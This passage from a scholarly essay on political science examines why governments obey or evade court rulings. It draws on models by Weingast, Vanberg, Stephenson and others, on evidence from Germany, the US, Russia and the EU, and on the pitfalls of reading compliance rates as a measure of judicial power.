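Even a famous ruling matters only in some situations. If *p* is already well above one-third, the groups will resist without a court's help. If it stays below one-third after the ruling, they still won't resist. Landau (2017), in *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review*, finds both ideas in legal scholarship, usually separately. Many scholars of American federalism treat outside support as a substitute for judges, arguing that courts can stay out of disputes in which politicians already defend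 the constitution. Social scientists who study rights more often argue that judges are ineffective without outside support. Landau thinks each view is right about some disputes, and that judges achieve most when they have some support but not so much that a ruling is unnecessary.

The example so far has a ruler who abuses everybody, but Weingast was more worried about a ruler who abuses one group and leaves the other alone, or shares the proceeds with it. Suppose the ruler harms only A, and A is certain to resist. B has nothing to gain from joining unless it fears being next. If B thinks that letting the abuse stand means it will later suffer the same loss of 3 with probability *q*, it expects to lose 3*q* by staying silent and 1 by resisting, so it joins if *q* is above one-third. If B also gains 1 from the abuse of A, it joins only if *q* is above two-thirds. If B gains 2, it is indifferent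 even when it is certain to be next.

That is roughly the position of a president's supporters. They like the policy the court struck down, and many of them don't expect the other party to do the same thing to them. The coordination explanation therefore has the same partisan problem as the explanation based on public support, but for a different reason. The supporters may respect the court and still see no benefit in resisting the president.

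Direct evidence for coordination is thin. Polls such as Verasight's record what people say they would do themselves, whereas the model depends on what they expect others to do. Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson found that people reacted to a court's objection in a way they did not to a legislature's, and that a court's approval never made a policy more acceptable. These findings fit the idea that a ruling against the government works as a signal, but they fit equally well with people trusting judges more than legislators.

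Strayhorn (2023), in *Lower Courts in Interbranch Conflict*, gets a similar result without any coordination. A ruling against the government has some chance of catching the public's attention. If it does, retaliating against the court would hurt the government more than losing the policy, so the government backs down. If it doesn't, the government retaliates and restores the policy. A high court may take up a lower court's ruling just to make it more prominent. In Strayhorn's model, the public always protects the court once it notices the dispute, whereas in Weingast's model everyone can notice and still do nothing.

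### Politicians who expect to lose

According to insurance theory, politicians accept independent courts, even without the threat of public outrage, because they expect to be out of power one day and to need protection. A party that obeys judges while it governs gives up some of what it wants in exchange for having courts to turn to when its opponents govern.

Whether a party gains from this bargain depends on how often it expects to win. Suppose it loses 2 units of benefit for each year it obeys the courts in office, and would lose 4 for each year in opposition without independent courts. If it expects to govern half the time, obeying the courts means losing an average of 1 unit a year to avoid losing 2. If it expects to govern 80% of the time, it loses 1.6 to avoid losing only 0.8. In this example, the party no longer benefits from respecting the courts once it expects to hold power more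 than two-thirds of the time.

*The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (Ramseyer 1994) used this reasoning to compare the United States with Japan. Both American parties expected to lose elections regularly and left judges alone. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed almost without a break from 1955 to 1993 and, in Ramseyer's view, used their control over judges' careers to keep judges obedient.

Matthew Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns*, modelled obedience to the courts as a bargain between two parties over many elections, in which each respects the courts as long as the other does. The bargain lasts only if elections are competitive, the judges are fairly moderate, and the parties are patient and risk-averse. Judges need to be moderate because a party that kept suffering severe defeats in court might prefer to take its chances without the courts.

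Tom Ginsburg (2003), in *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, applied the idea to the writing of constitutions. If no party is confident of winning the first elections, each has reason to create a strong court. Epstein and Knight (2018), in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*, point out that why politicians create a strong court is a different question from why later governments leave it alone. A party that wanted a strong court when it was unsure of winning might regret it after winning by a landslide.

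Ran Hirschl's *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, argues that elites who are losing ground in elections hand power to courts because they expect judges to share their outlook. In South Africa, the white minority's National Party took up the idea of an enforceable bill of rights once it could see that it would lose power. Such elites expect to keep losing and want judges to protect their policies, whereas politicians who empower courts as insurance expect to return to office and want fair treatment in the meantime.

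Hirschl explains why a declining elite would empower judges, but the people who take over need some other reason to obey them. The Federalists, who filled the courts on their way out of office in 1801, fit his account well, but Jefferson's party soon abolished the new judgeships.

Epstein and Knight are sceptical of insurance theory because politicians attack courts even where parties compete. One of their examples, Boris Yeltsin's suspension of Russia's constitutional court in 1993, is weak because Russia then had hardly any party system, so the theory would not have predicted restraint. Hungary is a better example because its governments had been losing elections regularly. After the constitutional court's activist first years, the legislature still refused to reappoint many of the original judges when their terms ended.

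Members of the US Congress also propose court-curbing bills fairly often, but a bill that doesn't pass is a weak counterexample. Expecting to lose power probably makes politicians more tolerant of courts generally, but we can't predict much from it about how they will react to a particular ruling against them.

### Officials who refuse to carry it out

A president needs other people's help to defy a court. Lawyers have to sign the filings, and someone has to keep the prisoner in the cell or withhold the money. Many of these people will still have careers after the president leaves office, lawyers can lose their licences, and some of them think the government should obey the law. A president who expects them to refuse may comply with the court rather than give an order that nobody carries out.

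The habits of agency staff can explain compliance that fear of a public backlash can't. Federal agencies often lose cases that voters never hear about, and they usually do at least most of what the judge orders.

Parrillo's study of contempt provides the best evidence that shame can lead officials to obey courts. Officials seem to care about being found in contempt even though higher courts block almost every serious penalty. The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017), which summarises the study, notes that the most common contempt findings carry no sanction. These findings still have influence because, in Parrillo's words, officials "live in a community with a strong norm of compliance with court orders." A judge who finds an official in contempt tells that community that the official has broken its rules. Parrillo concludes that the resulting shame is a substantial but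 imperfect deterrent.

Shame works less well when an official thinks something else matters more. The Regulatory Review describes a case in which the US Attorney General refused to name FBI informants. The trial judge held the Attorney General in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the finding and told the judge to use milder sanctions. Protecting informants probably brought little shame, at least within the Justice Department.

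The prospect of shame also does little to prevent carelessness, such as failing to check a database, though it can deter an official who is thinking about disobeying. In the Maryland deportation case, officials deported E.L.A. for the second time only weeks after Judge Gallagher had first found the government in contempt.

The norm still seems to have some force at the top of the US government. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) describes a 2025 hearing at which the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, pledged under questioning from five justices that the government would respect the Court's judgments and opinions. The same year, a Justice Department official insisted that the administration had always complied with all court orders. Baude and colleagues consider this a gross overstatement, but they point out that by making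 it, the official conceded that open defiance would be improper.

Grossmann suggested in March 2025 that much of the restraint on the administration came from Justice Department lawyers, who did not want to tell a judge that their client was disobeying. They asked for more time or promised to correct the facts. Their reluctance constrains the administration, but it also makes disobedience harder for everyone else to see, because the judge gets a request for an extension instead of a refusal.

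The weakness of the explanation is that presidents can change who works for them. Nelson warned in the same interview that heavy turnover in the Justice Department would alter how the government fought its cases. New officials may also value the opinions of different people, and if those people admire defiance, the officials could boast about being found in contempt.

### When a popular leader with a loyal staff loses

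The explanations disagree most about what happens when a popular president has replaced senior officials and government lawyers with loyalists and then loses a case over a policy that supporters love.

If governments obey courts because the public supports them, a president's obedience depends on his own voters, and the American evidence suggests that too few of them would object if he defied a ruling. Krehbiel thinks they might take more notice of a court that they regard as their own. Republicans can more easily dismiss a trial judge appointed by Joe Biden than a Supreme Court majority that includes several Trump appointees. Marquette's figures give this some support. In July 2026, 74% of Republicans who thought the Court rarely or never ruled for Trump approved of it, the same share as among Republicans who thought it often did. They were not punishing the Court for ruling against him,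 but the figures don't show whether they would object if he ignored it.

If the coordination account is right, we would expect a president to evade rulings rather than openly defy them, because delay and narrow readings never give people an obvious moment to resist. The public's response to open defiance would have lasting effects. If many people resisted, later presidents would be more careful. If nobody did, each group would expect less resistance from the others next time and the next ruling would be easier to ignore, so obedience that had seemed secure for decades could collapse after one unpunished refusal.

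In insurance theory, a government's popularity matters less than how long it will last. The theory predicts that a president whose party expects a close election in two years will still comply, however loyal the staff. But a president who can't run again may not share the party's concern about being in opposition. In that case, the theory mainly predicts that the party's legislators will urge restraint, which the president may or may not show.

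The president has already removed the reluctant officials, and should feel free to defy the court if they were the main obstacle. Whether removing them is enough depends on the order. A handful of loyalists can refuse to release one prisoner, but continuing to collect a tax that a court has struck down would take thousands of employees and the cooperation of taxpayers. Loyalty at the top of a department doesn't guarantee either.

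These protections can also fail together. A leader who wins by large margins can lose some voters and still win, sees less need for protection later, and has more years to replace reluctant officials. But leaders can misjudge how long they will stay in power. Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson found in 2021 that Poland's government would not lose public support by ignoring the country's constitutional court, but it still lost power at the next election.

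## How do judges rule when they expect to be ignored?

Judges may rule differently if they expect the government to ignore their ruling, an expectation called anticipated non-compliance. They may uphold a law that they think is unconstitutional, or write an order so loose that nobody can tell whether officials have carried it out.

German judges have good reason to worry that governments will ignore their rulings. In August 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (Vanberg 2005) describes how Bavaria resisted. The state's premier vowed that the crucifixes would stay, and more than 700,000 people signed a petition against the ruling. In December Bavaria's parliament passed a new law that again put a cross in every classroom but told school principals to look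 for a compromise if parents had serious objections.

The court had a quieter defeat over party funding. In 1992 it struck down a fixed payment to every party that won at least 2% of the vote. Two years later parliament largely restored the payment by introducing a bonus of 0.30 marks for each of a party's first 5 million votes.

### Vanberg's game

Vanberg treats such disputes as a game between a court and a government. The court reviews a policy that the government wants and the judges would like to annul. If they uphold it, the game ends. If they annul it, the government either complies or evades the ruling. If it evades, voters may notice and punish it, but neither side knows in advance whether they will.

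In a made-up example, evading a ruling is worth 4 to the government, but it loses 10 if voters notice. If voters notice with probability *p*, the government gains 4 − 10*p* on average by evading, so it evades when *p* is below 0.4.

The judges gain 3 if they annul the policy and the government obeys. They lose 5 if it defies them, because defiance makes the court look weak and may encourage more defiance. If they think the government will obey with probability *r*, their expected payoff from annulling is 3*r* − 5(1 − *r*), or 8*r* − 5. Their payoff from upholding the policy is 0, so they annul only if *r* is above 5/8, or 62.5%.

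Judges could predict the government's response with certainty if they knew *p* and the government's payoffs exactly, but they often don't know how badly it wants the policy. Suppose evading is worth 4 to half of all governments and 2 to the other half, and the judges can't tell which kind they face.

| Chance that voters notice | Average cost of evading | Government that gains 2 | Government that gains 4 | Chance of obedience | Judges' choice |
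|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Evades | Evades | 0% | Uphold |
| 30% | 3 | Obeys | Evades | 50% | Uphold |
| 45% | 4.5 | Obeys | Obeys | 100% | Annul |

The policy is equally unconstitutional in all three rows, and nobody disobeys the court in any of them, which makes compliance rates hard to interpret.

In the book's chapter *Transparency and Judicial Deference*, Vanberg writes that a government is under pressure to obey a court when the public supports the court and enough people are likely to find out about an evasion. Each condition has much less effect without the other. Suppose a government gains 4 by evading a ruling but loses only 3 if voters notice, because they care little about the court. It would evade even if it were certain to be caught.

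The crucifix ruling's main problem was a lack of public support. Bavarians knew what their government was doing, but many of them supported the government. The party funding ruling probably had too little visibility, because few voters follow funding formulas and the parties that would normally expose an evasion were receiving the money. The new law still passed, although fifteen Social Democratic legislators refused to vote for it and the federal president signed it only after a long delay.

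### Testing the model in Germany

Vanberg tested the model on the published decisions that the court's two senates, its main panels of eight judges each, made about statutes between 1983 and 1995. *Does Efficiency Trump Legality?* (Engel 2017) summarises the results. The court was more likely to strike down a statute after holding an oral hearing, which Vanberg took as a sign that the public was watching. It was less likely to do so in complicated fields such as social insurance, where voters would struggle to notice if the government evaded a ruling. It was also more likely to strike down a law that a newly elected government called unconstitutional, presumably because that government had no reason to keep it.

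Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, argues that judges use hearings deliberately to attract attention, though hearings might also be more common in cases that the government deserves to lose. In a sample of 232 German cases, those that later had a hearing did not get significantly more newspaper coverage beforehand, but their decisions got about 90% more articles than decisions in cases without one. A hearing takes at least a day of the judges' time, so they have reason to hold one mainly when they fear the government will evade the ruling and think publicity would help.

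To test this, Krehbiel extended Vanberg's data to 613 cases from 1983 to 2013 in which the court could choose whether to hold a hearing. If the government had filed a brief defending its law, he treated this as a sign that it might evade a ruling against it. He then estimated these probabilities, allowing for other features of each case:

| What the court did | Comparison | Probability |
|---|---|---|
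| Held a hearing | Government defended the law / did not | 17% / 6% |
| Held a hearing, when the government defended the law | Simple issue / complex issue | 25% / 12% |
| Held a hearing, when the government defended the law | Complaint from a citizen / other type of case | 24% / 11% |
| Struck down the law, when the government defended it | After a hearing / without one | 58% / 35% |

These results fit the model, but two details fit less well. Under the model, hearings should be associated with government defeats only when the government might evade the ruling, but the estimated association was at least as strong when the government had not defended its law. There were only 127 such cases and few had hearings, so the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. Krehbiel also found no direct effect of complexity on whether the court struck down a law, although Vanberg had found one. Complexity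 may still matter indirectly, by making judges less willing to hold a hearing, or Vanberg's result may not hold over the longer period.

In *Elections, Public Awareness, and the Efficacy of Constitutional Review*, Krehbiel (2019) argues that people pay more attention to constitutional disputes when a national election is near. In the earlier study, the court was more likely to strike down laws in the months before an election, but only if the government had defended the law and the election took place on schedule. This is what we would expect if judges were timing their decisions, since they can't plan around an election they don't know is coming.

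### Writing a vague ruling

Judges can also make defiance harder to see by writing vague rulings. Jeffrey Staton and Vanberg, in *The Value of Vagueness* (2008), assume that officials face worse consequences for departing from a clear ruling than from a vague one, because people can spot the departure more easily. Judges who expect cooperation should therefore write clearly. If they expect determined opposition, a clear ruling may only reveal their weakness.

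In the earlier example, suppose voters notice evasion of a clear ruling half the time and evasion of a vague one a fifth of the time. A government that gains 4 by evading obeys the clear ruling, because it would lose 5 on average by evading, but it evades the vague one. A government that gains 6 evades both. The judges should be vague only with the second government, which will disobey either way, because a vague ruling at least lets them avoid a public humiliation.

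Epstein and Knight report that Staton and Vanberg's examples of vague rulings include two German tax cases and the US Supreme Court's second ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1955). The Court told school authorities to desegregate "with all deliberate speed" but set no deadline, and many Southern districts used this to delay for years. Vagueness may have spared the Court some open defiance, but it also made evasion much easier. If judges overestimate the opposition and rule vaguely, they can cause the disobedience they feared.

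Ryan Black and colleagues (2016) later used word-counting software to measure the clarity of Supreme Court opinions, and found that how clearly justices wrote depended on how likely they thought non-compliance was. Epstein and Knight like the general approach but reserve judgment on the software, which its makers designed for ordinary speech rather than legal writing.

### Staying within what politicians will tolerate

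Epstein, Knight and Olga Shvetsova (2001) ask how far a court can go before politicians attack it. In their model, each politician has a "tolerance interval", the range of rulings he or she would put up with, even while disliking some. A court is safe if its ruling falls within every powerful politician's interval.

Suppose possible rulings run from 0 to 10 and the judges' favourite is 8. If the president tolerates anything from 2 to 6 and parliament anything from 4 to 9, the judges can safely choose anything from 4 to 6, so they pick 6, the closest to their favourite. If the president tolerates only 1 to 3, there is no overlap and every ruling will provoke at least one of them. The judges' best option may then be to avoid the case.

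The Russian Constitutional Court began work in 1991 and almost immediately took on disputes between the president, parliament and the regions. In September 1993 Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree. Within hours, the court ruled that the decree was unconstitutional and gave grounds for removing him. Yeltsin defeated parliament by force in October and suspended the court, which did not resume work until 1995. It then heard more cases about individual rights and fewer about who governed Russia. Epstein, Knight and Shvetsova interpret this as a retreat to subjects on which politicians were more likely to tolerate its rulings.

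Regional governments still routinely ignored the new court's decisions, and one even refused to publish them. In 2001 Vladimir Putin pushed through a law with strict deadlines for compliance. But as Vanberg points out, the law penalised only regional governments, not federal institutions. Putin could easily tolerate rulings that weakened his regional rivals.

The theory explains the Russian case well in hindsight. It would be more useful if we could measure the intervals in advance, because otherwise we may infer that a court exceeded them just because somebody attacked it. Evidence from Argentina partly avoids this problem. Epstein and Knight cite research showing that Argentina's Supreme Court tended to side with the government when political power was united and often opposed it when power was divided.

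Lower courts may be less cautious than high courts. Strayhorn reports that in about 53% of the cases in which the US Supreme Court overturned a federal law, it was affirming a lower court's decision. In Strayhorn's model, lower judges can risk ruling against the government because the high court will probably reverse them if the government seems likely to retaliate. The high court therefore gets involved in some disputes it would never have started, because refusing the case would leave the ruling in place and the courts exposed to reprisal.

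### What voters learn from a ruling

Vanberg's model assumes that the public already trusts the court. In *Court of Public Opinion* (2004), Matthew Stephenson asks when voters would have good reason to trust it. Voters often can't tell whether a policy is an abuse, so they may rely on judges, who know more about it. But voters can learn from a ruling only if the judges would probably have ruled differently on a better policy.

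Suppose 30% of the policies that people challenge are abuses. If a court annuls 80% of the abuses and 10% of the acceptable policies, a policy it annuls has a 77% chance of being an abuse. If voters think the court hates the government and annuls 80% of challenged policies whether or not they are abuses, the chance stays at 30% and voters learn nothing from the ruling. A ruling against the government is most persuasive when the court is friendly to the government. If such a court annuls 40% of abuses but just 1% of acceptable policies, the chance is 94%.

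This gives voters a reason to punish defiance even if they have no loyalty to the court as an institution. It also suggests that a court can lose its influence if it is too hostile to the government or so loyal that it upholds everything. *Judicial Review and Political Posturing* (2011), by Justin Fox and Stephenson, argues that a ruling can alert voters to a bad policy but can also rescue the leader from the policy's consequences. Leaders may then pass bold, foolish laws to impress voters and rely on judges to strike those laws down.

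### Governments that signal defiance

Judges can learn about a government from the laws it passes. In December 2008, German lawmakers authorised covert monitoring of suspects' online activity. The Constitutional Court had struck down a nearly identical state law months earlier, and constitutional lawyers warned that this one would fail too. Schroeder (2022), in *Pushing Boundaries*, tries to explain why lawmakers pass laws that the court is likely to strike down and how judges react.

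In Schroeder's model, some governments would obey a ruling against them and others would evade it, and the judges don't know which kind they are facing. An obedient government has little reason to pass a law that its own experts expect the court to annul, because it would probably be embarrassed and lose the law. A defiant government can keep the policy even if the court annuls the law. So if a government passes a law despite its experts' warnings, judges have more reason to think it will ignore their ruling too.

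With the payoffs from the earlier example, judges uphold the law if they put the chance of defiance above 3/8. Suppose 20 out of 100 governments are defiant. If all 100 pass the law, the chance of defiance is 20% and the judges annul it. If the 20 defiant governments and only 20 of the obedient ones pass it, the chance is 50% and the judges uphold it. But if judges always upheld such laws, the other obedient governments would want to pass them too. In equilibrium, about 33 of the 80 obedient governments pass the law, so the chance of defiance is 3/8 and the judges annul only some of the laws.

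Perversely, judges may therefore be more lenient towards a government that knowingly breaks the constitution than towards one that does so by mistake.

Schroeder looked at German federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015 that the court later reviewed. The court struck them down less often when lawmakers had dismissed credible advice that they were unconstitutional. The model predicts this, but lawmakers may have ignored the warnings mainly when they had good reason to think the experts were wrong. The 2008 law doesn't fit the model neatly, because the court found several of its provisions unconstitutional in 2016. According to *Signalling non-compliance threats*, a working-paper version of the study, legal scholars then complained that parliament's revised law only paid lip service to the ruling.

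If judges start out believing that the chance that a government will defy them is above 3/8, they uphold every law it passes. They then cannot discover that they were too pessimistic, because they never give the government an order it could obey.

### How a weak court can gain power

In *A Model of the Endogenous Development of Judicial Institutions in Federal and International Systems*, Clifford Carrubba (2009) models how a court that starts with no public support can come to be obeyed. Several governments have agreed on common rules, such as free trade, and each benefits if the others keep them. The court can therefore win obedience at first when its orders require little sacrifice. As people see governments obeying, they come to expect it and get angrier when one refuses. The court can then demand larger sacrifices.

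This resembles the US Supreme Court's early history and suggests that early caution can strengthen a court later. But if a court only gives orders that are easy for the government to follow, the public may conclude that governments obey courts only when it suits them.

The European Court of Justice grew powerful without any force of its own. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, tested whether it still paid attention to what governments wanted. Member states can submit written "observations" to the court, even in disputes to which they are not parties, so they counted how many governments supported each side. The more governments backed a side, the more likely it was to win. They concluded that governments' preferences substantially affected the court's rulings, because states might refuse to comply or might join together to change the law.

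Critics reanalysed the same data and argued that governments' threat to change the law was not credible. When governments tried to reverse controversial rulings, they failed to restrain the court, and non-compliance tended to produce more litigation rather than paralyse the legal system. Rulings may also match governments' positions because governments support the side with better legal arguments, or because their observations persuade the judges. However, *Tending the bar*, a study of how the court allocates cases, cites later research by Larsson and Naurin (2016) that also found the court moderating its rulings in response to governments' signals.

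### Do judges just follow the law?

Many judges would say that they decide what the law requires and leave the consequences to others, and some evidence supports them. Strayhorn describes the research on whether the US Supreme Court adapts its rulings to the other branches as "decidedly mixed". Most studies that compared the justices' decisions with the preferences of Congress and the president found little or no sign that the justices adapted.

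Legal merit matters in Germany as well. In Krehbiel's data, the odds that the court would strike down a law roughly doubled when another high court had filed a brief calling the law unconstitutional. These briefs come from experienced judges, so they are a reasonable measure of the strength of the legal case. Engel studied 255 decisions from 2011 and found almost no evidence that the judges' backgrounds, including which party had nominated them, influenced how seriously the court took a case. This counts against the idea that the judges are partisan, though they could still be cautious about provoking whichever party is in power.

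The modellers reply that strategic judges can also be principled. Krehbiel's model applies whether judges want to annul a law out of legal principle or ideology. A judge who cares deeply about the constitution may still prefer to wait for a case in which the government will obey. But some judges think they must declare the law even if everyone ignores them. Such a judge loses nothing from defiance, so the 5 in the example becomes 0 and the judge always annuls. The model explains little about a court full of such judges. Epstein and Knight accept that some judges care little whether their rulings take effect, and add that others misjudge how politicians will react.

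They also reply that if justices refuse the cases in which they would have to back down, studies of decided cases will miss most of their caution. Strayhorn notes that two studies that started from the laws Congress had passed, rather than from the Court's cases, did find signs of restraint. Research that Engel cites also found that pressure from Congress affected which cases the Court agreed to hear.

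These replies are plausible, but together they can explain almost any result. Obedience can be put down to the judges' correct prediction of the government's behaviour, refusal to their mistake, and a decision to uphold the law to their caution. The most convincing evidence would show judges changing their behaviour when evasion became easier to notice but the legal question stayed the same. Krehbiel's results on elections come closest, because an approaching election changes how much attention voters pay without changing what the constitution means.

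## Does a high rate of compliance show that courts are powerful?

Governments appear to obey courts most of the time. Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, found that US federal agencies generally comply with the Supreme Court, though they sometimes respond in self-interested ways. But if judges avoid rulings they expect the government to defy, even a weak court can look strong, because most of the rulings we observe are ones the government was willing to accept.

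### A weak court with a 93% compliance rate

Suppose a government commits 100 unlawful acts. It would obey rulings against 60 of them and defy rulings against the other 40. Judges predict its response correctly nine times in ten, and they rule against an act only if they expect the government to obey.

Suppose a government commits 100 unlawful acts, and would obey a ruling against 60 of them but defy a ruling against the other 40. The judges rule against an act only when they expect the government to obey. They correctly expect obedience in 54 of the 60 cases and wrongly expect it in 4 of the 40. They therefore rule against 58 acts and the government obeys 54 times, a compliance rate of 93%. But 46 unlawful acts still stand. The government defies the court over 4 of them, and the judges do not rule against the other 42, including 6 that the government would have given up.

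The table compares this court with two others.

| Acts the government would give up | How the judges choose | Rulings | Rulings obeyed | Compliance rate | Unlawful acts that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Rule against every act | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| 60 | Guess right 90% of the time | 58 | 54 | 93% | 46 |
| 10 | Guess right every time | 10 | 10 | 100% | 90 |

We can't rank these courts by their compliance rates. The boldest court has the lowest rate but stops the most unlawful acts, while the court with a perfect rate lets the government get away with 90 acts out of 100. Caution still isn't necessarily a mistake, because 40 acts of open defiance might encourage many more.

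Judges seem able to anticipate when a government might not comply. Cheruvu and Krehbiel (2022) argue in *Delegation, Compliance, and Judicial Decision Making in the Court of Justice* that the European Court of Justice keeps cases with a greater risk of non-compliance away from its smaller panels of judges.

### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states usually keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars concluded that most violations come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and that consultation and practical help work better than punishment.

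Downs and colleagues accept the observation but not the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. She finds that orchestras that have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to commit to, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

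The important question is therefore how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. States that can't threaten much punishment can still have an excellent record of compliance, but only if they sign shallow treaties.

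Much of the evidence fits. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50–70%. States made most of their cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, before ratifying it. When states agreed to more demanding trade rules in the 1990s, they also made violations easier to punish by having the new World Trade Organization authorise retaliation unless all its members objected.

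The arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they made deep cuts but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This is fair, but it shows that their argument depends heavily on guessing what would otherwise have happened.

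Court orders also vary in depth, and a government that obeys a shallow one gives up very little. The comparison with treaties is imperfect, because a state has to consent to a treaty, whereas judges can order a government to do something it would never have agreed to. If court orders are shallow, it is mainly because judges are cautious and because of the cases people bring to them.

### Missing cases and easy orders

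The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a member state to the European Court of Justice for breaking EU law, but it first raises its concerns and negotiates. Most of these disputes never reach the court, and the Commission wins nearly 90% of those that do (Toshkov 2013, *Games of Compliance*). The Commission has no strong enforcement powers of its own. It may spend time and money on a case only for the state to ignore the law anyway (Cheruvu 2022, *When does the European Commission Pursue Noncompliance?*).

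Andreas Hofmann describes interviews by Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone that suggest the Commission has deliberately brought fewer cases to win governments' goodwill. Anyone who judged compliance by the number of cases might conclude that governments were complying more.

The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its own cases. In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax used simulations to study how this can distort researchers' conclusions, including those about whether lower courts follow the Court's doctrine.

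Researchers also select which cases to study. *A Public Strategy for Compliance Monitoring* (2013), a World Bank paper, notes that most studies of compliance look at high-profile political cases and largely ignore the far more numerous routine claims. This could bias the results in either direction, because voters are more likely to notice defiance in a famous case, but the government often has more to lose by obeying.

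Judges can also raise the compliance rate by asking for less. If a court orders an agency only to reconsider a decision, the agency can comply by reaching the same decision with better reasons. The second ruling in *Brown* was so vague that a Southern school district could do almost nothing and still claim to be complying.

Loose orders can also lower a court's compliance rate. *Rational Remedies* (2019), a study of how judges enforce states' international obligations, finds that judges write less clear orders when they are unsure how a state should change its policy. A flexible order lets them draw on local knowledge but puts less pressure on the state to comply. Some non-compliance may therefore result from a sensible order rather than a weak court.

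A government can also obey an order in full and lose almost nothing. Landau (2016) gives two American examples in *Political Support and Structural Constitutional Law*. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on guns near schools exceeded Congress's power to regulate commerce between states. Congress passed nearly the same ban again, adding a requirement that the gun had moved in or affected interstate commerce, and courts have almost always upheld it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let one or both houses of Congress cancel agency decisions. Congress worked around the ruling, for example by using its control of agency budgets. A researcher could reasonably record both cases as compliance.

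Landau also studied Colombia's Constitutional Court, which limited presidents' emergency powers and stopped them from staying in office indefinitely. The court was much less clearly successful when it tried to reduce presidents' control over policy and strengthen the weak Congress. Landau thinks its success depended mainly on how much support it had from other institutions and civil society.

### When judges and politicians agree

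Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence of judicial power if judges and politicians wanted the same things. Robert Dahl argued in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) that the US Supreme Court usually wanted the same things as the coalition that controlled Congress and the presidency. Presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average, so the Court never disagreed with that coalition for long.

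Dahl tested this with 38 cases in which the Court had struck down a federal law within four years of its passage, when the coalition behind the law was probably still in power. Congress and the president eventually got their way in 17 of the 23 cases about major policies, but in only two of the 15 about minor ones. The Court mostly won when its opponents didn't care very much. It held out longest over child labour, which Congress first outlawed in 1916. The Court did not accept a ban until 1941.

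Dahl still thought the Court had some power. It could constrain agencies and state governments, and it could sometimes settle a question that divided the ruling coalition, as it did with school segregation.

Scholars have re-examined Dahl's argument many times, starting with early work such as Casper's *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* (1976). Dahl counted only federal laws, which left out state laws, against which the Court was more effective. He also relied on an official list of the laws the Court had struck down. Whittington's later search found many more cases before the Civil War, but most of them had low stakes, which fits Dahl's argument quite well.

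*The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker* (Epstein, Knight and Martin 2001) responded by treating the justices as strategic. Justices may side with a ruling coalition because they share its views or because they fear how it would react to losing. We could tell which when the coalition weakened, because justices who had been afraid of it would quickly start ruling against it more often, while those who agreed with its policies would have no reason to change.

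Baumgardner and TerBeek argue in *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) that Dahl's views are "no longer defensible". His views fit less well when control of Washington changes hands every few years, because justices appointed by several presidents over decades can't agree with every short-lived majority.

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) examines how much court rulings change society. Ten years after *Brown v. Board of Education*, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. By the early 1970s about 90% did. In between, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and federal officials began threatening to cut off funding to segregated districts. Rosenberg concludes that courts can rarely produce major social change without help from politicians or the public. A compliance rate would not have shown most of the early failure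 to desegregate, since many Southern districts had not yet been sued and so had no order to disobey.

*Rethinking Supreme Court power in the study of judicial impact* (2021) replies that scholars have underestimated courts' impact by measuring their power instead. A ruling can matter without forcing an official to do anything, for example by encouraging people to campaign for a new law. The officials who threatened to withhold school funding also relied on the Court's view that segregation was unlawful, so the Court deserves some of the credit. But the timing fits Rosenberg's account better, and it is hard to show that Congress acted because of *Brown*. Even if a ruling does inspire a campaign, that doesn't show that the court can make an unwilling government obey.

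### Plans that governments drop

A compliance rate can also make a court look weaker than it is. If ministers expect to lose in court, they may drop an unlawful plan before anyone sues, and nobody will count this as compliance.

Suppose the government in the example of 100 unlawful acts now asks its lawyers for advice first. They identify 50 of the 60 acts that it would give up after a ruling, and it drops those 50. It goes ahead with the other 10, and with the 40 for which it would defy the court. The judges still guess correctly nine times in ten whether the government will obey, so they rule against 9 of the 10 and 4 of the 40. The government obeys 9 of the 13 rulings. The compliance rate has fallen from 93% to 69%, although the court has prevented or reversed 59 unlawful acts instead of 54.

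*Papers on the Political Economy of the European Union* (Fjelstul 2019) models officials who make such concessions by following a law more closely than they otherwise would. Schroeder's model of German lawmaking also includes governments that hold back laws because their experts expect the court to annul them.

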